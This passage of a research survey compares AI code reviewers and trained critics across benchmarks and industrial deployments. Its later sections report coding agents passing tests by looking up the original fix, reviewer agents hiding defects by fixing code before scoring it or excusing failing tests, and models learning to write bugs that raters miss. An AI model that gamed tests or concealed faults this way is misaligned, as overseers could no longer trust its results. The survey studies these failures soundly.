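On the repository tasks, the reviewer agent and best-of-4 scored about the same, with the reviewer agent higher for six models and lower for seven. Self-Refine scored below best-of-4 for 12 of the 13 models, and for Claude Opus 5.5 it did significantly worse than a single attempt. For the four main models, a difference on DeepSWE has to exceed roughly 4 to 7 points to be significant, so the individual rows are weak evidence. No technique made a significant difference on the new contests.

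The average gains from all of these methods were also small. On DeepSWE, four agent runs with the best available selection method scored less than one point higher than a single run. Best-of-n is a weak baseline for correctness because code with few analyser warnings can still be wrong. With both Gemma models, its score on HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, fell as the number of samples increased. Matching best-of-n does not show that a reviewer is useful, and a better way of choosing among samples might clearly outperform both.

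Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 51 beat a single attempt on every measure they targeted. Compared with best-of-n at about four calls, only one technique, CodeChain, was significantly better on its main target, while 22 were significantly worse and 43 showed no clear difference. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two such wins. The multi-agent pipelines used the most calls, with a median of about eight. Seven of the ten pipelines beat a single attempt on all their targets, but only one beat best-of-8.

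Several features of the design could have limited the reviewer's performance. Kadam matched the methods by calls rather than tokens, and the iterative methods often stopped early, using about 60% of the calls they were allowed. The reviewer and generator used the same model in every run, so the study does not show whether a stronger or different reviewer would have done better. The reviewer also had no information about how the generator had arrived at its code.

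### Reviewers that see the author's work log

A coding agent leaves a log of its messages, searches, edits and test runs. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer finds more faults when it can read that log. Three combinations of model and coding tool each attempted the 113 DeepSWE tasks, producing 339 implementations. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed all of them with each of two review tools, making six configurations.

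Luo and colleagues scored the reviews mainly by recall, the share of reference comments that a review found. A model wrote these comments, 882 in total, by comparing each implementation with the benchmark's own solution and listing the implementation's faults. In a separate check on 100 human-reviewed code changes, the same procedure recovered 81% of what the human reviewers had raised.

| Information given to the reviewer | Average recall | Recall for faults that explain a failed test |
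|---|---|---|
| Code change and repository only | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| Full log | 25.9% | not reported |
| Code first, then the log to challenge the first assessment | 27.1% | 32.5% |
| Reviewer's own selection from the log | 27.8% | 31.7% |
| Only the messages in the log | 29.0% | 30.8% |
| List of questions, each linked to evidence in the log | 30.4% | 40.4% |

The full log helped in four of the six configurations and slightly hurt in the other two, both of which involved code written by GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The reviewers opened only about 10% of the log's text. The best method first turned the log into a short list of questions, each tied to a recorded event, a place in the code and a check to run.

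The log of a task for cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects, contains an example of how such a lead can arise. The coding agent wrote that its new conversion path would still respect custom conversion functions registered by the user. The reviewer tested that claim with a custom function that always returned 999. The existing path returned 999, but the new one returned 1, so it had ignored the custom function. The agent's claim was wrong, but it was useful because the reviewer checked it. A reviewer that accepted such claims unchecked could reach the same kind of false agreement that Qiu and Gill observed.

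The size of the benefit is uncertain because only the reviewers given the log could see the original request. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the code was supposed to do, which a reviewer in a repair loop normally knows already. The best method's 4.5-point lead over the full log does not have this problem, since both included the request. The 40.4% in the last column is also based on only 51 reference comments.

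Across the six configurations Luo and colleagues tested, the question-list method produced 1,994 comments and matched 574 reference comments, while review without the log produced 1,945 and matched 428, so the extra recall did not come simply from writing more. The study did not measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, and no generator revised its code in response to them.

A typical review with the question list cost $1.13 to $2.06, compared with $0.36 to $0.56 for one without the log. Supplying only the messages cost $0.45 to $0.60 and captured most of the average gain, though less of the gain on faults that explained a failed test. When GPT-5.5's code went through one of the two tools, both reviews found 71 of the same reference faults, the question-list review found another 58, and the review without the log found a different 28. Reviews, like patches, can be resampled,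 and two reviews without the log would have cost less than one with the question list, but Luo and colleagues do not report how many faults such a pair would find together.

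## Experiments in training critics

Most of the reviewers described so far are prompted general-purpose models. Researchers can also train a model to review code, and the reward they choose affects which part of the review improves. Test results are enough to reward a correct verdict, but rewarding a useful explanation also requires a generator to revise the patch, because the explanation's value depends on that revision.

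### How CTRL trains a critic

Xie and colleagues used their probability model of fix and break rates to motivate a trained critic called CTRL. The critic and the generator both started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic changed during training. The training set contained 18,820 programming problems with tests. Each critique consists of an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the prompt forbids the critic from writing the solution.

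The first stage produces example critiques. The generator writes a program, a sandbox runs it on the tests, and a fixed template turns the result into a hint. If every test passes, the hint says that the program is correct and recommends brief praise. If every test fails, it recommends asking for a rewrite from scratch. If only some fail, it gives an input with the expected and actual outputs, and if the program crashes, it gives the error. The critic sees the hint while writing its critique but is told not to mention it, and Xie and colleagues discard any critique that does.

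The researchers then remove the hints and train the critic to reproduce the same critiques from the problem and the program alone. They use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The critic now has to reach the same conclusions without test results.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes a model's outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The critic reviews a program without a hint, the generator revises the program, and the sandbox runs the tests on the revision. The reward R(y) is 1 if the revised program y passes them all and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic's parameters, θ, to maximise the average reward over problems, first programs, critiques and revisions:

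J(θ) = E[R(y)]

A single reward is a poor guide to the quality of a critique, because some programs are much easier to repair than others. CTRL therefore samples eight critiques of the same program and compares their results. The advantage of critique i is

A_i = (R(y_i) − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight critiques lead to a passing program, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so training makes the first two more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

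This method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Xie and colleagues first tried an older method that trains a second network to predict the reward, but the network's predictions were unstable. They suggest that the quality of a critique depends on the whole text, which makes it hard to tell which words led to the reward.

### What each stage changed

The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. The critic had no test results in any condition. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for passing and failing programs.

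| Feedback on the first program | Pass@1 | Fix rate | Break rate | Macro F1 of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.5% | 23% | 61.19 |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.8% | 38% | 68.55 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 5.1% | 11% | 69.10 |
| Fully trained critic, two rounds | 14.18% | 7.9% | 12% | – |
| Fully trained critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.8% | 11% | – |

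Supervised fine-tuning raised the verdict score by more than seven points but left pass@1 unchanged. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 by 3.4 points with almost no change in the verdict score. Judging programs and helping to repair them are therefore at least partly separate skills.

The separation is less clean than the averages suggest. The percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 165 problems, or 825 first programs, of which 65 were correct. After supervised fine-tuning, the critic's reviews led to 29 incorrect programs being fixed and 25 correct ones being broken. After reinforcement learning, 39 were fixed and 7 broken. That is 28 more correct programs than after supervised fine-tuning, 18 of them because fewer working programs were broken. A critic can break fewer working programs by giving harmless advice or by changing its verdicts to accept more correct programs.

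The separate F1 scores for passing and failing programs give some support to the second explanation. During reinforcement learning, one rose from 41.3 to 45.0 while the other fell from 95.5 to 93.2. The published table assigns the rising score to failing programs, but the labels are probably swapped, because more than nine in ten programs failed and a critic could not score so low on the common class and so high on the rare one. If the rising score belongs to passing programs, the critic did get better at recognising correct code, though the stable average does not show it.

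The reward contains no term for the verdict. If the critic wrongly rejects a correct program and the revision still passes, the critic receives the same reward as it would for accepting the program. This may be why the verdict score changed so little.

The critic was trained on only one round of review, but the benefit continued over several. After five rounds, pass@1 reached 16.24%, compared with 9.21% for the untrained critic. After one round, the trained critic matched an untrained critic that could see the test results, both at 11.76%, so training with hints and rewards made up for the missing tests, at least on average. Giving the generator those results without a critique produced only 8.97%.

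Three rounds of review can take seven model calls, but Xie and colleagues' tables don't include a result for seven independent attempts. Two other training studies did compare revision with independent attempts. *Critique-RL* (2025) reports that a cycle of answer, critique and revision used computation more efficiently than three independent answers. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains agents for open-world tasks, reports that revision guided by a critic gained more than a fresh attempt at the same budget.

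### Small critics and larger generators

CTRL also improved programs written by GPT-4o, a stronger model than the critic, with gains of 0.2 to 2.4 points on three benchmarks. The table shows GPT-4o's pass@1 after one round.

| Critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.61% | 32.32% | 77.67% |
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 20.24% | 35.36% | 76.67% |
| GPT-4o itself | 20.97% | 34.82% | 77.41% |
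| CTRL | 23.03% | 33.39% | 77.83% |

On CodeContests, GPT-4o repaired 6.3% of its wrong programs and broke 12% of its correct ones when CTRL reviewed them, compared with 2.9% and 9% when it reviewed its own. After five rounds the gap was wider, with scores of 25.45% for CTRL and 20.61% for self-critique. But on LiveCodeBench, CTRL helped less than either GPT-4o's self-critique or the untrained model it was built from. Averaged over the three benchmarks, CTRL led self-critique by only 0.35 points after one round and 1.7 after five.

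In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents working on whole repositories. The critic reads the agent's log every five or ten steps, names any serious error and suggests a direction, without writing commands or code. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised the resolve rates of six agents by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, and all the gains were statistically significant.

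Some of that gain could come from adding any second model, even an untrained one. With an untrained 4-billion-parameter critic, Qwen3-32B submitted a patch in 90.0% of its runs, up from 74.8%, although its resolve rate rose only from 8.8% to 10.2%. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also compared the trained critic with the untrained one. Supervised fine-tuning on critiques by Claude Opus 4.6 added 1.2 to 14.4 points, depending on the agent, and a second stage of training added another 0.6 to 5.0. The agents were small or older models, so it is still unclear how much a leading agent would benefit.

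### Rewarding the verdict and the repair together

Several later methods reward critics for both correct verdicts and helpful critiques. *RefCritic* (2025) adds a reward for successful revision to one for correct verdicts, which improved revision. Training on verdicts first also helped, and it takes less compute because no generator has to write a revision. *Critique-RL* also begins with verdicts, then adds a reward for helpfulness. When the second stage omitted the verdict reward and a limit on how far the critic could drift, both the verdicts and the final answers got worse.

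A helpfulness reward can thus make a critic's verdicts less accurate unless something else keeps them accurate. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar dependence in a system that builds web pages. A critic rewarded only for its verdicts did better on one benchmark, and one rewarded only for helpfulness did better on another. Training in two stages beat both, and also beat mixing the two rewards from the start. The proposed explanation is that a critic needs a stable idea of correctness before it can learn from the outcomes of revisions.

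### Training a generator to judge

*Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used verdict training to make the generator itself write better code. In 80% of the training examples, the model wrote a program and received a reward equal to the share of tests the program passed. In the other 20%, it read a program by another model, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. It received 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of its reasoning.

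| Share of verdict examples | LiveCodeBench | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| 0% | 56.6% | 45.7% |
| 20% | 59.0% | 47.2% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 46.2% |
| 100% | 56.6% | 44.5% |

These results are for Qwen3-4B. The 8-billion-parameter version showed a similar improvement, averaging 49.8% when trained on program-writing alone and 51.5% when trained on the mixture. The LiveCodeBench figures may be slightly too high, because Ruan, Jiang and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which saved version of each model to keep. A model trained only on verdicts scored slightly lower on average than one with no further training, perhaps because it was not trained to write full solutions.

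The model's judgement improved during training, but its verdicts did not help select among its own finished programs. For each LiveCodeBench problem, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote ten programs and reviewed each one 64 times. Choosing the program with the most positive verdicts did not improve results. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the training helps the model catch mistakes while it is still reasoning, and that this advantage disappears when it sees only the final program. The result agrees with the experiments on untrained self-critique. However, the experiment tested only selection and the model did not revise its programs, so it does not show whether the model's explanations would have helped.

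*SWE-Critix* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to a separate reviewer for coding agents. A verdict that matches the test results earns +1 and any other output earns −1. Here too, the reasoning affects the reward only through the verdict.

### Explanations as training material

Critiques can also help a generator when they are used only during training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, tested this on mathematics and science questions with a method called Critique-GRPO. They started with a Qwen2.5 model that, after reinforcement learning, still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They gave it one of three messages about its failed answers and asked it to revise them.

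Telling the model only that its answer was incorrect led to a correct revision for 7.05% of these questions. Adding the correct final answer made no difference (6.88%). A step-by-step critique that identified the errors raised the figure to 55.37%. Further sampling had largely stopped improving results on these questions, so an explanation had the most room to help.

Critique-GRPO adds such revisions to the training examples when every first attempt at a question fails. The model receives no critique at test time. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 42.66% after the best training method without critiques, 44.62% after training with bare verdicts and 47.08% after training with reasoned critiques. The difference between bare verdicts and reasoned critiques was about 2.5 points after training, compared with an eightfold difference in repairs.

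GPT-4o wrote the reasoned critiques in this experiment, so they may have helped partly by supplying knowledge that the smaller model lacked. A second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.13% when trained on its own critiques, almost the same as when trained on GPT-4o's (68.26%) and higher than when trained on verdicts alone (66.03%).

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the content of a critique matters or only its presence. A student model answers a question, and a stronger teacher criticises the answer and writes a better one. The student then learns to produce the better answer from the question, its own answer and the critique. The test used about 10,000 problems and varied only the critique. Students saw either a critique of their actual error, a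 real critique of an unrelated problem, or the same generic sentence every time.

| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Specific but irrelevant | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| Generic | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |

The relevant critiques did best on all three sets of mathematics problems, and the irrelevant ones did worse than a sentence with no information. The largest differences are the least certain because AMC23 has 40 questions and AIME24 has 30, so a five-point lead on AMC23 is two questions. The 1.5-point lead on MATH-500 is smaller but comes from 500 questions and three training runs. The order is the same in *FeedbackEval*, where advice from a model without the solution did worse than a fixed message, although that advice was used for a single repair and not for training.

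Neither study trained on code, but Kapusuzoglu and colleagues' student models still improved on HumanEval, from 59.7% to 64.6%. These models learned to use critiques. Models that learned to write them instead reached 60.3%, and their score on a standard test of instruction following fell from 76.9% to 55.6%. As in *Critique-Coder*, training on criticism alone prepared models poorly for other tasks.

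### Explanations for human reviewers

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), people read the critic's explanations. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and uses the ratings to train later models, which can learn to write the bugs that contractors miss. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, to help contractors find these bugs.

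Training CriticGPT required code with known faults, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one as a reviewer would. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries. Contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. A reward model was trained to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Raters knew which bug to look for in the altered programs. They agreed less often about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on unaltered code were much worse.

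Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's natural errors. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the humans' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, and also to unfamiliar libraries and hard-to-find bugs.

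A critique with more claims is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues made this tradeoff adjustable. Their search procedure generates 28 critiques of a program, adds a bonus to each critique's reward model score for every passage it comments on, and picks the critique with the highest total. With a larger bonus, the selected critiques include more real bugs and more invented ones. They did not know which setting would be best for training later models, and finding out would have required a separate round of training for each setting.

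People working with CriticGPT did better on this trade-off than the model could alone. They wrote more thorough critiques than people without help, and they included fewer invented bugs than the model did because they often deleted its comments. A generator in a repair loop may be less selective, so a setting that suits human readers could lead it to make needless revisions. The programs were short, and McAleese and colleagues did not test bugs spread across many lines or files.

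### What a reward for repair leaves out

CriticGPT's reward depends on what people think of an explanation, and CTRL's depends on what happens after it. Neither reward directly measures whether the explanation is true. One of CTRL's published critiques shows how reward and truth can differ. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counted the substrings that met each condition and added the totals, so it double-counted any substring that met both. For the string "10" and k = 1, it would return 6 instead of 3.

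The critique correctly rejects the program and mentions the overlap, but it also falsely claims that the program doesn't consider every substring, and it recommends using nested loops to check each one instead. That approach gives correct answers but takes longer on long strings. If the revision passes the tests within the time limit, this critique receives the same reward as one that recommends subtracting the substrings counted twice. A maintainer who relied on it would misunderstand the fault.

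Advice of this kind may have contributed to a rise in timeouts that Xie and colleagues noticed. On LiveCodeBench, 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL's critiques exceeded the time limit, compared with 10.5% of the first programs. The revisions also changed more of the code than revisions made after self-critique. The reward gives no credit for keeping a change small or for running faster than the time limit requires.

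The reward can also fail to reflect the quality of an explanation. A correct diagnosis gets no reward if the generator fails to implement it, and a poor one gets full reward if the generator ignores it and finds the fault alone. Comparing eight critiques averages out only some of this noise. Gandhi and colleagues avoided the problem by not selecting critiques based on whether the agent solved the task, which they thought depended more on the agent. In their second stage, a model judge compared ten critiques and picked the best and worst based on whether the guidance was correct and clear.

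After supervised fine-tuning, only 29% of the small critic's guidance was both correct and specific, compared with 67% of its teacher's. Another 53% of the critic's guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague. Judging the text itself addresses this weakness, but the judge can also be wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 was both the teacher and the judge that picked the training pairs.

Tests are an imperfect source of reward even without a critic. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes coding agents that learned to pass tests by looking up the original fix or by similar shortcuts. Across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of an agent's attempts passed this way. Penalising such behaviour during training cut the figure to 0.6% and raised the share of legitimate passes from 40.2% to 60.5%. A critic whose reward comes from the same tests has a similar incentive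 to help the generator pass, even through shortcuts.

The Qwen Team also used reviewer agents to provide reward for tasks that tests cannot cover well, such as building a whole repository from a written description. The agent turns the description into a checklist, inspects the code and scores it. To check these scores, the team had the agent rate up to four repositories for each of 104 tasks and compared the repository it rated highest with the one that did best on the original project's tests. They rewrote the agent's instructions five times, each time in response to a failure they had observed or to test whether more detail would help.

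| Change to the reviewer's instructions | Best repository chosen |
|---|---|
| Run tests instead of only reading the code | 57.9% |
| Also test the program as a whole | 63.9% |
| Do not repair, excuse or rely on the generator's work | 62.4% |
| Read only the relevant parts of the code | 67.4% |
| Follow longer and more detailed rules | 59.6% |

With about 100 tasks, differences of a few points could be chance. Some reviewers failed by fixing a bug before scoring the code, which hid the defect they were supposed to report. Others ran the generator's own tests or argued that a failing test did not matter. Longer rules made the choices worse, apparently because the model could not follow them all. With the fourth set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of four reviewers, but it chose the best repository only 70.4% of the time.

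Scores of this quality still had some value as a filter. The Qwen Team trained a model on 9,139 examples that the reviewer had rated highly, and it scored 23.5, compared with 21.6 for a model trained on the same number of random examples. A model trained on all 19,050 examples, without a reviewer, scored 24.8, so the reviewer's selection made a small training set more effective, but using about twice as much data worked better.

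A reviewer's accuracy can also decline as the generator improves, because the remaining mistakes differ from those the reviewer was trained on. *ExecuCritic* (2026) therefore trains its critic on programs written by the current generator. *No More Stale Feedback* updates the critic and the agent together, and the critic's advantage over a fresh attempt grew towards the end of training.

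## Evidence from industrial use

Software companies run reviewer agents on production codebases, where developers decide whether to accept a patch or act on a comment. These decisions don't measure the same thing as hidden tests. A developer may reject a working patch because it slows the program, or ignore a correct comment because the fault doesn't matter yet.

### Google's filter for finished patches

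*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters that Google places around a repair agent so that developers see fewer bad patches. The abstention filter estimates the agent's chance of success from the bug report alone. If the estimate is below 0.5, the agent does not attempt the bug. The validator checks each finished patch.

The validator first runs ordinary programs that discard a patch if it breaks the build or fails the tests of code that depends directly on the changed files. If the bug report includes a test that reproduces the fault, the patch must pass that test instead. The validator also discards a patch if the agent's own last test run failed.

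Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the bug report and the original version of the files the agent edited, and writes a fix specification, usually a diagnosis and a list of properties that a correct fix should have. A second call receives the report, the patch, the agent's test results and the specification, and returns a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. The score is 0 after a negative verdict. After a positive one, it is the exponential of the average log probability of the words in the response, most of which belong to the explanation. The score is therefore higher when the model gave more probability to the words it wrote.

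Cambronero and colleagues tested the validator on three sets of bugs from Google's code. The first set had 174 bugs reported by people, and the researchers used a hidden test to judge whether each patch worked. The second had 198 null pointer exceptions in Java that the agent had tried to fix in live use. The third had 50 bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that detect errors such as memory faults while a program runs.

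The table shows results for the human-reported bugs, with 20 repair attempts per bug. Both columns are averages over bugs.

| Patches shown to developers | Share that work | Share of working patches that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All that pass the build and regression tests | 14% | not reported |
| Those with a positive verdict | 16% | 54% |
| Top quarter by confidence score | 21% | 36% |
| Top tenth by confidence score | 29% | 16% |

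The verdict alone helped little. Counted by patch instead of by bug, the model accepted 76% of the correct patches it received and 42% of the incorrect ones. Correct patches made up 19% of those it received and 30% of those it accepted, an increase by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 1.4 for SpecRover's reviewer.

A graded score works better than a binary label because it ranks the accepted patches. A team can then set the cutoff by how many patches its developers have time to read. A cutoff based on rank also keeps working if a new model shifts all the scores up or down. However, the strictest setting hid 84% of the working patches.

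For the Java crashes, a positive verdict again added little, but keeping only the top tenth of patches raised the acceptable share from 38% to 62%. For the sanitizer bugs, the same cutoff raised it from 50% to 62%. Reading more patches worked better still, even without help from the model, since at least one of four patches that passed the reproduction test was acceptable 74% of the time.

The abstention filter kept 39 of the 174 human-reported bugs and raised the agent's success rate from 11% to 21%. It also dropped about 30 of the 47 bugs that the agent had fixed in at least one of its 20 attempts. With both filters and the strictest cutoff, 53% of the patches worked, but only 12 bugs remained. The validator reads the same bug reports as the abstention filter, so it could in principle have rejected patches for bugs the agent was unlikely to fix. Cambronero and colleagues suggest that seeing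 a patch makes a model more likely to accept it.

### How the specification can mislead the validator

When the model read the full log of the agent's work instead of the specification, it rejected only 7% of the incorrect patches that reached it, compared with 58% when it had the specification. The log itself may have made the model more lenient, so the missing specification may not explain the whole difference.

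A specification can also repeat the agent's mistake. In one case, the agent had to recognise test runs from a particular tool and give them a different link. It guessed from existing test files that the `archive_file` field identified these runs, but the correct field was `ts_version`. The specification also named `archive_file`, so the validator accepted the patch, and its explanation described the logic as a perfect match for the specification.

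In another case, a payment form showed unwanted decimals after a customer applied reward points. The bug report concerned only that situation, but the agent removed the decimals everywhere. The specification identified the right method but did not limit the change, and the validator accepted the patch with a score of 0.63. A correct patch for another bug scored 0.65, so although the score can separate good patches from bad ones on average, it is weak evidence about any single patch.

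### What happens to the explanation

Google's validator filters finished patches but doesn't return its explanations to the generator. Only its verdict and score affect what developers see. The experiment therefore measures the value of the validator's judgement, but not whether its explanations would improve a patch. Returning the explanations to the generator might be worth trying, because 91% of the patches the validator rejected were wrong, so few correct patches would be revised needlessly.

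*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* describes Meta's repair agent, in which a judge writes a reason and a verdict for each patch. The system discards rejected patches and logs the result for later analysis. The generator's feedback comes from tests and static analysis, which it receives while it works. On 123 real test failures, this feedback raised the share of solved tasks from 28.5% to 42.3%, but the median number of steps rose from 6.8 to 11.8.

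When Meta's judge rejected a patch, engineers agreed 86.7% of the time. They had labelled 187 of the 244 patches in that test unacceptable, so rejecting every patch would have produced 76.6% agreement. In three months of production use, engineers reviewed 80% of the fixes the agent generated and merged 25.5% of all generated fixes.

### Developers' replies to CodeRabbit

CodeRabbit is a commercial reviewer agent that comments on pull requests. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 31,073 of its comments, each with a developer's reply, from 10,191 pull requests in 239 open-source projects. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

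Of the comments that developers rejected, 42.0% were valid but suggested changes the developers did not want. For example, CodeRabbit recommended adding error handling to a function, and the developer replied that the prototype did not need it yet. The other 58.0% were invalid, made up of false alarms (43.3% of all rejections), comments outside the purpose of the pull request (10.0%) and comments about something the developers had already dealt with (4.7%). False alarms therefore made up about 24% of all the comments that received a reply.

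| Subject of the comment | Comments | Accepted | Rejected as invalid | Rejected though valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of other software, such as libraries or databases | 1,230 | 33.6% | 40.8% | 17.0% |
| Missing or wrong functionality | 13,457 | 36.2% | 35.8% | 20.7% |
| Checks on input values | 5,496 | 36.4% | 33.8% | 23.8% |
| Logic | 2,351 | 40.4% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| Documentation | 1,430 | 39.9% | 28.7% | 25.8% |
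| Alternative approaches | 3,619 | 32.0% | 24.6% | 34.7% |
| Organisation of code | 2,383 | 38.7% | 23.5% | 30.7% |

Comments about program behavior were most often invalid, while comments about structure were more often valid but unwanted. In one false alarm, CodeRabbit warned that a page would request data forever, but the developer explained that the loop would end because the server decided whether another page existed. Lin and colleagues attribute 43.0% of the false alarms to a poor understanding of the system's design and 43.4% to misreading the code under review. Only 10.3% came from code in other files, so giving the reviewer more files would not remove most false alarms.

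The percentages depend on who replied. CodeRabbit wrote 332,693 comments in these projects, and more than 90% received no reply. Some developers may have made the change without answering, and others may have ignored the comment. GPT-5.1 labelled nearly all the replies. It was instructed to count a reply as a rejection unless it showed agreement or called in a colleague, so some unclear replies may have been counted as rejections. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month until the data end in September 2025.

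### Comments that developers marked as resolved

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues used a different measure in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026). They counted a comment as resolved if someone on the project marked its discussion as resolved on GitHub. They collected 54,791 comments by five agents in 342 Python projects, but compared only three of the agents because the other two had written just 78 comments between them.

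| Agent | Comments | Resolved | Share of resolved comments about missing or wrong functionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

The last column shows the mix of resolved comments, not how often developers resolved each type. Of Copilot's resolved comments, 21.8% were about alternative approaches, 19.8% were about documentation and the rest covered other subjects. Developers acted on about 74% of all comments about structure, style and documentation, compared with 67% of those about behaviour. Copilot's higher rate may therefore be partly because its requests are easier to satisfy.

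These rates are far higher than CodeRabbit's, mainly because the studies count different things. A developer can mark a comment as resolved after deciding to do nothing, or follow a comment without marking it. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions and found that developers had accepted the feedback in 114. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), which covers 300 open-source projects, instead counts code suggestions that entered the codebase. By that measure, developers adopted 16.6% of agents' suggestions, a significantly smaller share than they adopted from human reviewers.

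The best predictor of whether developers acted on a comment was an inline code suggestion, an edit they can apply directly on GitHub. They acted on 75.5% of comments with such a suggestion and 64.6% of those without. They acted slightly less often on longer comments, especially those about the program's behaviour. They also acted less often on comments with an explanation than on those without, but only about 1% of comments had none, and most of those dealt with simple matters such as documentation or naming. Among comments with explanations, developers acted slightly more often on those that cited a rule, an example or a benefit.

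Together, these features predicted very little about whether developers would act on a comment. Given one comment that developers acted on and one they did not, the statistical model ranked them correctly 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The project, the developer and the fault probably matter more than how the agent writes the comment.

These figures also don't show that explanations make patches worse or that inline edits make them better. An agent may offer a ready-made edit mainly when the fault is simple, and write at length when it is hard. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) points out that a code change after a comment is only a recorded response. A company could test the effect of explanations by hiding them from a random half of its developers and comparing the patches that follow, but none of these studies assigned feedback at random. Their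 records are better evidence about cost, trust and what real projects accept.

### Missed bugs and false alarms

OpenAI deliberately accepts some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers will stop using a noisy reviewer, and then it will catch nothing. If p is the probability that a comment is correct, they want comments with a high value of

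p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a comment takes 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm also damages the developer's trust by the equivalent of 10 minutes. A comment that would save an hour if correct is worth making when p, the probability that it is correct, is above 21%. If it would save only 10 minutes, p has to be above 75%. A reviewer should therefore report a possible security fault on fairly weak evidence, but not a doubtful point of style.

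When a reviewer provides the reward for training a code-writing model, Trębacz and colleagues prioritize catching as many errors as possible over avoiding false alarms, because false alarms during training don't take up developers' time. As with CriticGPT, a threshold chosen for human readers may also be wrong for a repair loop, especially since reviewers often reject correct code in controlled tests such as Jin and Chen's.

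Better information can reduce both missed faults and false alarms. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 search the whole repository and run code, it found more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms than when it was given only the code change.

Lin and colleagues trained small models to filter out CodeRabbit comments that developers would reject. The best model would have hidden 87% of the rejected comments. Of all the comments it would have hidden, developers had rejected 68% and accepted or discussed the rest. Its F1 score was 76%, but predicting rejection for every comment would score about 72% if the test comments had the same rejection rate as the full set.

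Anthropic also filters its reviewer's comments. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, several agents search for bugs in parallel and then check their findings to remove false alarms. Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That figure is hard to compare with CodeRabbit's 24% because it omits false alarms that engineers ignored. CodeRabbit's rate would be 2.3% if it were calculated over all comments, including those without replies. InfoQ (2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, which does not approve pull requests itself.

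### Human and agent authors

Agents now review a large share of the code that agents write. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents were the only recorded reviewers on 59% of the reviewed, agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, though people may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment.

At OpenAI, authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by the company's Codex agent, compared with 53% on those written by people. The reviewer also found fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code than in human code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster when it had less computation. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, but the two sets of pull requests could also contain different kinds of faults. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer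 similarly effective on both. They see a greater risk in teams treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

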